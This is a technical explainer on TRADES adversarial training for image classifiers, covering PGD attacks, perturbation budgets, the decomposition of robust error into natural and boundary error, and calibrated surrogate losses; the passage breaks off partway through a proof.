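# TRADES and the decomposition of robust error into natural and boundary error

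## Adversarial examples and training against them

TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization) is a method for training image classifiers so that small malicious changes to an image do not change the classifier's answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). The method uses the fact that a classifier's error under attack equals its error on ordinary images plus its boundary error, the share of images that it gets right but that an attacker can push into a wrong class. Its loss has one term for each part and a weight, beta, that sets the balance between them. The main alternative, PGD adversarial training, has a single term and no such weight.

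### Scores, probabilities and losses

A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From these it computes a score $z_i$ for every class $i$. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the largest probability, so crossing it changes the prediction. With two classes, a single score $f(x)$ is enough. Its sign gives the class, and the boundary lies where $f(x)=0$. Zhang and colleagues develop their theory for this two-class case.

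Training needs a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for an image with true class $y$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}(p, y) = -\log p_y.$$

It is near zero when the network gives the true class almost all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same classes:

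$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence from $p$ to $q$ is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as $q$ assigns less probability to classes that are likely under $p$. The formula does not use the true label. The value depends on the order of the distributions. If $p$ is (0.9, 0.1) and $q$ is (0.6, 0.4), the divergence from $p$ to $q$ is about 0.23 and the reverse is about 0.31 (with natural logarithms), although the same class is more likely under both. Cross-entropy is the special case in which $p$ puts all its weight on the true label.

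Most of the experiments on TRADES use four labelled image datasets. CIFAR-10, the one used most, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images in 100 classes, according to TIB's library catalogue entry *CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100* (2024). Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 object categories, and *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) uses a network trained on over a million of its images for its demonstration.

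### A panda and a gibbon

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every input value up or down by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. The change was invisible to the human eye, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The cross-entropy loss for "panda" rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96. *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview, reprints the pictures with both confidence figures.

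An adversarial example is an image that is close to the original under some measure of distance but that the classifier labels incorrectly (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such images a year before the panda example. They also noticed that a perturbation computed for one network could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. Research on the problem continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses a panda to introduce it.

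Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score, $w^\top x$, to explain why such a small change matters. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ moves the score by $w^\top \eta$. If each entry of $\eta$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as the matching weight, the contributions add up to $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so at $\epsilon = 8/255$ the score moves by about $96m$, while no single colour value moves by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way.

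### The perturbation budget

"Looks the same to a person" is hard to write as a formula, so researchers substitute a limit on size. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change $\delta$ that the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Two norms account for nearly all the work:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The l-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single value. Under an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker may alter every colour value in the image, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit file. The l2 norm measures the total length of the change, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. A budget is hard to interpret without its norm. For example, a perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 has an l2 length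 of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget of 128/255 that *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses on the same images.

Papers on CIFAR-10 often give the l-infinity budget as 0.031, which is 8/255 (0.0314) rounded to three decimals. Athalye and colleagues equate it with 8/256, but the difference is too small to matter. On ImageNet, Rice and colleagues use 4/255.

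The budget is a narrow convention. A real attacker could rotate an image or bend it slightly, and either change would be huge when measured by a norm. Robustness figures in this literature apply only to the stated norm and budget.

### Finding the perturbation: PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda with a single step. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved every input by $\epsilon$ in that direction. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects itself after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. One step is

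$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the perturbed image after $t$ steps, $y$ the true label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $L$ the loss (normally cross-entropy) and $\alpha$ the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per colour value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ reduces each entry to plus or minus one. $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any point outside $x+S$ to the nearest point in it. For l-infinity, the projection clips the perturbation, setting any entry above $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ and any entry below $-\epsilon$ to $-\epsilon$.

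The attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas ordinary training changes $\theta$ to lower it. The method is still called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. The attack normally starts from a random point $x^0$ inside the budget.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but had nearly equal loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They granted that isolated higher peaks might exist, so a failed PGD attack is evidence of robustness but does not prove it.

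### Training on the attacked images

PGD adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The trainer then chooses weights in the outer minimisation to keep that loss low on average over images and labels. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch and updates the weights on the cross-entropy between the network's predictions for the perturbed images and their true labels. The clean images serve only as starting points for PGD. Each update changes the network slightly, so the trainer runs the attack afresh on the next batch.

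Training on adversarial examples predates PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean loss and FGSM loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it above 86%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet and obtained robustness to single-step attacks. However, when Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at larger perturbation budgets, the network fitted the narrow family of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

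Multi-step training closes that gap but takes more computation, because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) gives the rule of thumb that training takes the ordinary time multiplied by the number of attack steps. Its ImageNet run, the first to scale PGD training to that dataset, used 53 machines. Small networks sometimes failed under PGD training, assigning every image to one class, even though the same networks learned well from clean images. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to geometry, since a boundary that must stay clear of a whole box around each image has to bend more than one that only separates the images.

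### What the attacker knows

PGD uses the network's gradients, which can't be computed without its weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network and its defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and must either query the model or craft images on a substitute network and hope that they transfer to the target. The US standards agency NIST (2025) keeps this distinction in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

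A defence tested only against black-box attacks can appear much more robust than it is against white-box attacks. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD classified 50.0% of images correctly under a seven-step white-box attack. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack used gradients from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when the gradients came from a copy trained only on clean images. With no attack, the network scored 87.3%.

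### The position in 2018

PGD training stood out in 2018 largely because so many other defences had failed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which deprives attacks of useful gradients but does not eliminate adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. PGD training, one of the two that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

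PGD training lowered the natural accuracy (the share of unmodified test images classified correctly) of Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured the tradeoff between natural and robust accuracy at several budgets with a smaller network. They also tried training on batches that were half clean and half perturbed. Each cell below gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under an attack with the budget in that row.

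| l-infinity budget | Ordinary training | Half clean, half perturbed | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% / 0.99% | 90.13% / 69.10% | 89.64% / 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 92.20% / 0.08% | 88.27% / 55.60% | 86.54% / 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 92.20% / 0.00% | 84.72% / 37.56% | 79.57% / 41.93% |

At 8/255, PGD training raised robust accuracy by 42 points but lowered natural accuracy by almost 13. This tradeoff is worthwhile only for someone who expects attacks. Tsipras and colleagues suspected that some such tradeoff is unavoidable, and proved that it is for a simple artificial dataset.

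There were only crude ways to change the balance between natural and robust accuracy. Lowering the perturbation budget in training recovers natural accuracy, but it prepares the network for a weaker attacker. Mixing in clean images gives finer control, and in the last row it raised natural accuracy by about five points and lowered robust accuracy by about four. But Goodfellow and colleagues tried no other mixing weight after one half worked, and no theory connected the weight to the two kinds of error. The min-max objective has no term for clean images and no parameter for the balance. Zhang and colleagues criticized it on these grounds, arguing that the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the error under attack, but that the bound may be loose on hard problems and may fail to capture the trade-off at all.

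## Splitting robust error into natural and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues obtained the missing parameter by splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error, which a trainer can weight separately. The two add up exactly to the robust error for every classifier, data distribution and perturbation budget, and the proof only requires sorting inputs into three groups.

### The identity and its proof

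Take two classes with labels $y=-1$ and $y=+1$, and a score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the prediction. The product $f(x)y$ is positive when the prediction is right. Let $B(x,\epsilon)$ be the set of inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, including $x$ itself. For a random input $X$ with label $Y$, the natural, robust and boundary errors are

$$R_{nat}(f) = \Pr[f(X)Y \le 0],$$

$$R_{rob}(f) = \Pr[\exists X' \in B(X,\epsilon): f(X')Y \le 0],$$

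$$R_{bdy}(f) = \Pr[f(X)Y > 0 \text{ and } \exists X' \in B(X,\epsilon): f(X)f(X') \le 0].$$

A score of exactly zero is an error under either label. If $f$ is continuous, the condition $f(X)f(X') \le 0$ means that $X$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, because the score must pass through zero somewhere on the line from $X$ to $X'$. The identity is

$$R_{rob}(f) = R_{nat}(f) + R_{bdy}(f).$$

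Every input fits exactly one row of this table, where 1 means that the input adds to that error:

| Prediction | Natural | Boundary | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at $x$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right at $x$, but not everywhere in $B(x,\epsilon)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right everywhere in $B(x,\epsilon)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the prediction at $x$ is wrong, the attacker succeeds without changing the input, since $x$ belongs to $B(x,\epsilon)$. When the prediction is right, $f(x)$ has the same sign as $y$, so $f(x)f(x') \le 0$ holds exactly when $f(x')y \le 0$, and an attacker who can change the prediction can make it wrong. The robust entry therefore equals the sum of the other two in every row, and averaging over the distribution gives the identity. The argument also holds for more than two classes, because any change from the right class makes the prediction wrong.

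The same three groups appear in current training methods. *Robust Alignment* (2026) sorts training images into misclassified, boundary and non-boundary samples. It applies the full perturbation to non-boundary samples and a moderate one to boundary samples, on the grounds that perturbation strength on boundary samples hardly affects final robustness, while a milder perturbation helps natural accuracy.

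### Measuring the split on a test set

To measure the split, an evaluator first runs the classifier on each test image without any attack. A wrong answer counts as a natural error. If the answer is right, the evaluator attacks the image and records a boundary error if the attack succeeds. Published results usually give accuracies instead, in which case boundary error is natural accuracy minus robust accuracy.

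The table below applies this decomposition to Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results under a 20-step PGD attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.031. The last column divides boundary error by natural accuracy to give the share of correct predictions that the attack overturned.

| Training method | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-noise regularisation | 5.36% | 94.49% | 99.85% | 99.8% |
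| PGD adversarial training | 12.70% | 40.26% | 52.96% | 46.1% |
| TRADES, beta 1 | 11.36% | 39.50% | 50.86% | 44.6% |
| TRADES, beta 6 | 15.08% | 28.31% | 43.39% | 33.3% |
| Another robust-optimisation defence | 72.93% | 3.53% | 76.46% | 13.0% |

The TRADES network with beta 6 misclassified 1,508 of the 10,000 test images without an attack and another 2,831 under PGD. Compared with PGD training, its natural error was 2.4 points higher and its boundary error 12 points lower, so its robust error was 9.6 points lower. Boundary error differed by only 0.76 points between PGD training and TRADES with beta 1. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because sampling error on a rate near 40% is about half a point with 10,000 images.

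The last row shows why boundary error is a poor target by itself. Only correctly classified inputs count toward boundary error, so it can never exceed natural accuracy. A network can have a boundary error of 3.53% because it classifies few inputs correctly.

Natural error on a test set can be counted exactly, but a measured boundary error is only a lower bound because a failed attack does not prove robustness. For the network trained with beta 6, Zhang and colleagues' accuracies imply a boundary error of 28.49% under 1,000-step PGD, 23.54% under DeepFool and 3.68% under their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. All three attacks were run on the same network, so its true boundary error on these images is at least 28.49%.

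A weak attack can also reverse the ranking of two networks by robustness. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, robust error was 15.97% with beta 1 and 18.76% with beta 6, which makes the beta 1 network look better even though it is less robust. The attack found so few boundary errors that the difference in natural error determined the ranking.

### Alternating labels on a line

Zhang and colleagues used an artificial distribution to show how much natural and robust error can differ. The input is a single number, uniform on $[0,1]$. The interval is divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$, whose labels alternate from left to right, starting with $-1$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ there are ten stripes, five with each label. The input fully determines the label.

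The Bayes classifier predicts the more probable label at every input, which gives it the lowest possible natural error, here zero. But each stripe is only as wide as the budget, so an attacker can move any input into a stripe with the other label. For example, the input 0.03, whose label is $-1$, can be moved to 0.12, where the Bayes classifier correctly predicts $+1$. A classifier that predicts $+1$ everywhere is wrong on half the line, but no perturbation changes its prediction.

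| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always $+1$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No classifier can have a robust error below 1/2 on this distribution. Each $x$ in a $-1$ stripe can be paired with $x+\epsilon$ in the $+1$ stripe to its right, and each point is within the other's perturbation budget. If a classifier is robustly correct at $x$, it predicts $-1$ at $x+\epsilon$, where the true label is $+1$. It can therefore be robustly correct on at most one point in each pair, and the pairs cover the whole line.

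The solution to the TRADES objective tends to the Bayes classifier as beta goes to zero and to the constant classifier as beta grows without limit. The example depends on perturbations that change the true label, so whether real images force a similar choice is a separate dispute.

### When a perturbation changes the true label

The identity still holds when a perturbation changes the true label, but boundary error then includes cases where the classifier is right to change its prediction. On the striped line, the Bayes classifier's prediction changes only when the true label does, yet every such change counts toward robust error.

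*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of classifier failure. A classifier is too sensitive if its prediction changes when the true label does not, and too invariant if its prediction stays the same when the true label changes. If every perturbation in the budget preserves the true label, invariance failures occur only outside the budget, so the two problems stay separate. If some perturbations in the budget change the true label, reducing one kind of failure can increase the other.

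Whether a perturbed input $x'$ counts as a failure depends on what the prediction there should match. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in use by this choice. The prediction-change definition compares $f(x')$ with the prediction at $x$. The corrupted-instance definition compares it with the true label of $x$, and this is the robust error in the identity. The error-region definition compares it with the true label of $x'$. A stricter definition, which they attribute to Suggala and colleagues, requires the prediction to differ from both true labels. Applied to the striped line, the definitions rank the two classifiers very differently:

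| A perturbation succeeds if the prediction at $x'$ differs from | Bayes | Always $+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| the prediction at $x$ | 1 | 0 |
| the true label of $x$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| the true label of $x'$ | 0 | 1 |
| both true labels | 0 | 1/2 |

The Bayes classifier is worse than the constant classifier under the definitions in the top two rows and better under the others. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) concluded that the apparent conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from an inexact definition of an adversarial perturbation and disappears under their definition. The constant classifier also shows why it is a weak standard to judge robustness by whether predictions change. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that such a classifier is perfectly consistent, but its accuracy can be as low as one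 divided by the number of classes.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because a successful attack then guarantees a wrong answer at $x'$. They showed how much the choice of definition matters using rules that output "yes" only if certain bits of a random bit string are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 2 bits and the learned rule checks 20. An attacker needs about 10 bit flips on average to change the learned rule's answer, mainly because that rule almost always answers "no". The attacker needs at most 3 flips on average to reach a string that the learned rule gets wrong.

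The error-region definition is hard to use in practice because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, perturbed inputs usually have no labels. The paper therefore uses the true label of $x$.

Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, tried to train with the error-region definition anyway. They assume an oracle that knows the true label of every input and define the calibrated robust error as

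$$R_{cali}(f) = \Pr[\exists X' \in B(X,\epsilon): f(X')\,f_{oracle}(X') \le 0].$$

Their first theorem states that $R_{rob}(f) \le R_{cali}(f)$, so reducing the calibrated error also limits the usual robust error. The theorem requires only that the decision boundaries of $f$ and the oracle are not exactly the same, which is too weak. On the striped line with $\epsilon=0.1$, flipping the Bayes classifier's answer on a sliver of width 0.01 in the middle of the stripe from 0.4 to 0.5 makes the boundaries differ. The robust error is still 1, but the calibrated error is 0.21 because only inputs within 0.1 of the sliver add to it. The inequality does hold if the two boundaries never meet, because any path that crosses both then passes through a region where the classifier and the oracle disagree.

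No oracle is available for photographs, so Huang and colleagues train a second network to shrink each perturbation pixel by pixel until the image should keep its label. On CIFAR-10, with a small residual network, one version of their method had a natural accuracy of 84.1%, compared with 82.8% for TRADES. Its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 54.9%, compared with 51.7% for TRADES, but under a Carlini–Wagner attack the two were nearly equal, at 50.8% and 50.9%. These tests still score each answer against the original image's label, so they can't show whether the calibrated error fell.

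### Noisy labels and wrong answers near the boundary

Label noise also affects how robust error divides into natural and boundary error. Suppose 90% of annotators call a blurry image a cat, the rest call it a dog, and the test label is one annotator's answer. If the classifier predicts "cat" and the image is far from the decision boundary, its expected natural error and robust error are both 0.1. If the image is close to the boundary, its expected natural error is still 0.1, but its expected boundary error is 0.9 and its robust error is 1. Changing this image's label from "cat" to "dog" moves it from boundary error to natural error.

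Uncertainty also affects the target of training. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true label probabilities. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, observed that this generally fails for the min-max loss of PGD training, which pulls the prediction at every $x'$ towards the label probabilities at $x$. The result is a network whose predictions vary less than the truth. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the network with the true probabilities at $x'$:

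$$R_{SCORE}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{true}(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)\right].$$

The true distribution minimizes SCORE. In a one-dimensional simulation with 60,000 samples, training on SCORE nearly recovered the true probabilities, while training on the min-max loss did not. But the simulation used the true probabilities, which are unavailable in real training.

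Pang and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the KL divergence with a true distance. SCORE then differs from the usual robust loss by at most a constant $C$, which measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. A trainer can minimise the usual loss as a substitute until it reaches $C$. Below that, the network is smoother than the true probabilities. In their simulation $C$ was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when the usual loss fell below that value.

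A misclassified input near the boundary is a simpler case. It belongs to natural error only, even if a small perturbation would correct the answer. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, work with a quantity that includes such inputs. Their boundary susceptibility $B_\epsilon(f)$ is the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the prediction, whether or not it was right. It does not depend on the labels, which makes it easier to analyse, but adding it to natural error counts some inputs twice. The exact identity becomes a pair of bounds:

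$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_0 + B_\epsilon(f)\right) \le E_\epsilon \le E_0 + B_\epsilon(f),$$

where $E_0$ and $E_\epsilon$ are the natural and robust error minus the Bayes classifier's natural error. Both limits are attainable on the striped line. The Bayes classifier has $E_0=0$ and $B_\epsilon=E_\epsilon=1$, which meets the upper bound. A classifier that gives the wrong answer in every stripe has $E_0=B_\epsilon=E_\epsilon=1$, which meets the lower one. Its boundary error is zero, although every input lies near its boundary, because it has no right answers to overturn.

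### The split class by class

Average error can hide large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured natural and robust error for each CIFAR-10 class with a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Subtracting natural error from robust error gives the boundary errors below.

| Class | Natural error, ordinary training | Natural error, PGD training | Boundary error, PGD training | Robust error, PGD training |
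|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 39.5% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 34.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 28.2% | 34.3% |

Under ordinary training, robust error was 100% in all four classes. PGD training cut the boundary error for cars by 70 points and raised their natural error by only 4.3. For cats, it cut boundary error by 40.8 points but raised natural error by 23.5. Natural error accounts for more than half of the resulting 48-point gap in robust error between cats and cars. The difference in boundary error understates how fragile the cat predictions are, because fewer of them were correct before the attack. The attack overturned 73% of the correct cat predictions and 30% of the correct car predictions.

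*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) finds that the cat class lies much closer to dog, bird and deer than to automobile and truck. Xu and colleagues proved in a simple model that robust training can widen the gap in natural error between classes. They drew two classes from bell-shaped distributions, one more spread out and therefore harder to classify. Compared with the linear classifier that minimizes natural error, the one that minimizes robust error has its boundary closer to the harder class. This raises natural error for that class and lowers it for the easier one.

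TRADES does not remove the disparity in robust error between classes. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, raising beta from 1 to 6 cut average boundary error from 43.1% to 29.9% but raised average natural error from 14.6% to 19.6%. Robust error in the worst class fell from 84.7% to 77.6%, but the gap between that class and the average grew slightly, from 27.0 to 28.3 points.

Their remedy, Fair Robust Learning, uses the split directly. It tracks each class's natural and boundary error on held-out images and gives more weight to any error that is too far above average. Their formula for boundary error omits the condition that the prediction is correct, so it would count some images twice, but the averages they report for PGD training do add up (15.5% + 40.9% = 56.4%).

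Reweighting cut the worst class's natural error from 33.8% to 22.5% but lowered the worst boundary error only from 55.9% to 54.2%. When Xu and colleagues put more weight on the boundary error of the deer class alone, that error fell but the class's natural error rose. A larger training budget for the weak classes worked better. Combining it with reweighting brought the worst boundary error down to 44.5% and the worst robust error from 82.7% to 69.5%, while average natural error rose by 1.5 points.

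Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, found that the class that does worst under attack on the training set may not be the one that does worst on the test set, which is a problem for reweighting. Their method adds a penalty based on the robust confusion matrix, which records how often attacked images of each class are classified as each of the other classes. It does not use the split between natural and boundary error. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network as Xu and colleagues, using AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines four attacks.

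| Training method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Robust accuracy, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.72% | 47.38% | 35.34% | 12.90% |
| TRADES | 82.54% | 49.05% | 33.49% | 20.70% |
| Confusion-matrix penalty | 82.86% | 49.73% | 33.13% | 34.90% |

The penalty raised the worst class's robust accuracy by 14 points over TRADES, while average boundary error changed by less than half a point. The gains were much smaller on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, TRADES had a worst-class robust accuracy of 1%. On Tiny ImageNet, a network with an average robust accuracy of 31.30% scored 0% on its worst class, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised the worst-class score to 4%.

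## Deriving a loss that can be minimised

The identity expresses robust error as the sum of two counts, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly. Each image adds either 0 or 1 to the natural error, and a tiny change to the network's weights almost never changes a prediction, so the gradient of the count is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues note that finding the weights that give the fewest errors is NP-hard even when the perturbation budget is zero, so no algorithm solves every case efficiently unless P equals NP. They therefore bound both counts from above using a surrogate loss, a function of the score with useful gradients, and train the network to lower the bound.

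### Classification-calibrated losses

With two classes, a surrogate loss $\phi$ turns the product $f(x)y$ into a penalty that normally falls as the product rises. The average penalty is the surrogate risk, $R_\phi(f) = \mathbb{E}[\phi(f(X)Y)]$. Lowering this risk helps only if the scores that minimise it also give the right decisions. Calibration guarantees this, and Zhang and colleagues take the condition from Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006).

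Consider a single input whose label is $+1$ with probability $\eta$. If the classifier gives it the score $\alpha$, the expected penalty is

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha).$$

Let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest value of $C_\eta$ over all scores, and let $H^-(\eta)$ be its lowest value over scores that are zero or have the opposite sign to the Bayes classifier's decision. The loss is classification-calibrated if $H^-(\eta) > H(\eta)$ whenever $\eta \ne 1/2$, so that a wrong decision always gives a higher $C_\eta$ than the best right one.

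The hinge loss, $\max\{1-\alpha, 0\}$, passes this test. For $\eta = 0.8$, its expected penalty is lowest at a score of 1, where it is 0.4, and is at least 1 for any score at or below zero. The logistic loss, $\log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$, is the two-class form of cross-entropy, measured in bits. For the same input, its expected penalty is lowest at a score of about 1.39, where it is 0.72, and is again at least 1 for any score at or below zero.

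The perceptron loss, $\max\{-\alpha, 0\}$, is not calibrated. A score of zero gives zero loss whatever $\eta$ is, so a network can reach the lowest possible loss by giving every input a score of zero. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, restate the test that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative derivative there. The perceptron loss fails this test because it has a corner at zero and so is not differentiable there.

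### The psi-transform

Calibration says that wrong decisions cost more, and the psi-transform measures how much more. For an input with $\eta = 0.8$, the wrong decision errs 80% of the time and the right one 20%, a difference of $\theta = |2\eta-1| = 0.6$. The transform gives the smallest rise in surrogate loss that must accompany a rise of $\theta$ in error:

$$\psi(\theta) = H^-\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right) - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right).$$

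If this difference is not convex in $\theta$, $\psi$ is the largest convex function below it. Zhang and colleagues list four calibrated losses with their transforms. The last column below, calculated by inverting each transform, shows how far the natural error can be above its minimum when the surrogate risk is 0.01 above its own.

| Loss | $\phi(\alpha)$ | $\psi(\theta)$ | Excess error allowed |
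|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max\{1-\alpha,0\}$ | $\theta$ | 1% |
| Sigmoid | $1-\tanh(\alpha)$ | $\theta$ | 1% |
| Exponential | $e^{-\alpha}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 14.1% |
| Logistic | $\log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | $\tfrac{1-\theta}{2}\log_2(1-\theta)+\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\log_2(1+\theta)$ | 11.8% |

The general inequality behind the last column is

$$\psi\big(R_{nat}(f) - R^*_{nat}\big) \le R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi,$$

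where $R^*_{nat}$ and $R^*_\phi$ are the lowest values that any function can reach. Wherever $f$ disagrees with the Bayes classifier, the expected error rises by $\theta$ and the expected penalty rises by at least $\psi(\theta)$. Wherever they agree, $f$ adds no excess error, and its excess penalty cannot be negative. Because $\psi$ is convex, the inequality survives averaging over inputs.

### The upper bound, line by line

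Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues applies to any distribution, any score function $f$ and any $\lambda > 0$. It requires a calibrated, non-negative $\phi$ with $\phi(0) \ge 1$, and it gives

$$R_{rob}(f) - R^*_{nat} \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X' \in B(X,\epsilon)} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big).$$

The last term is the regulariser. The proof starts from the identity, with $R^*_{nat}$ subtracted from both sides:

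$$R_{rob}(f) - R^*_{nat} = \big(R_{nat}(f) - R^*_{nat}\big) + R_{bdy}(f).$$

This line is exact. The psi-transform then replaces the bracket with $\psi^{-1}(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi)$. The result is only an upper bound, because $\phi$ also penalises correct predictions made with low confidence. For example, an input whose label is always $+1$ and whose score is 0.5 has a hinge loss of 0.5 but causes no error.

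Next, the proof drops the condition that the prediction is right:

$$R_{bdy}(f) = \Pr[X \text{ near the boundary},\ f(X)Y > 0] \le \Pr[X \text{ near the boundary}].$$

The right-hand side is the boundary susceptibility from the previous section, so misclassified inputs near the boundary now count twice. The overcount can't exceed the natural error, so it is at most 15 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained with $\beta = 6$. The boundary term no longer depends on the label $Y$, so a trainer can also compute it on unlabelled images.

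The proof then writes the probability as the average of an indicator, which is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

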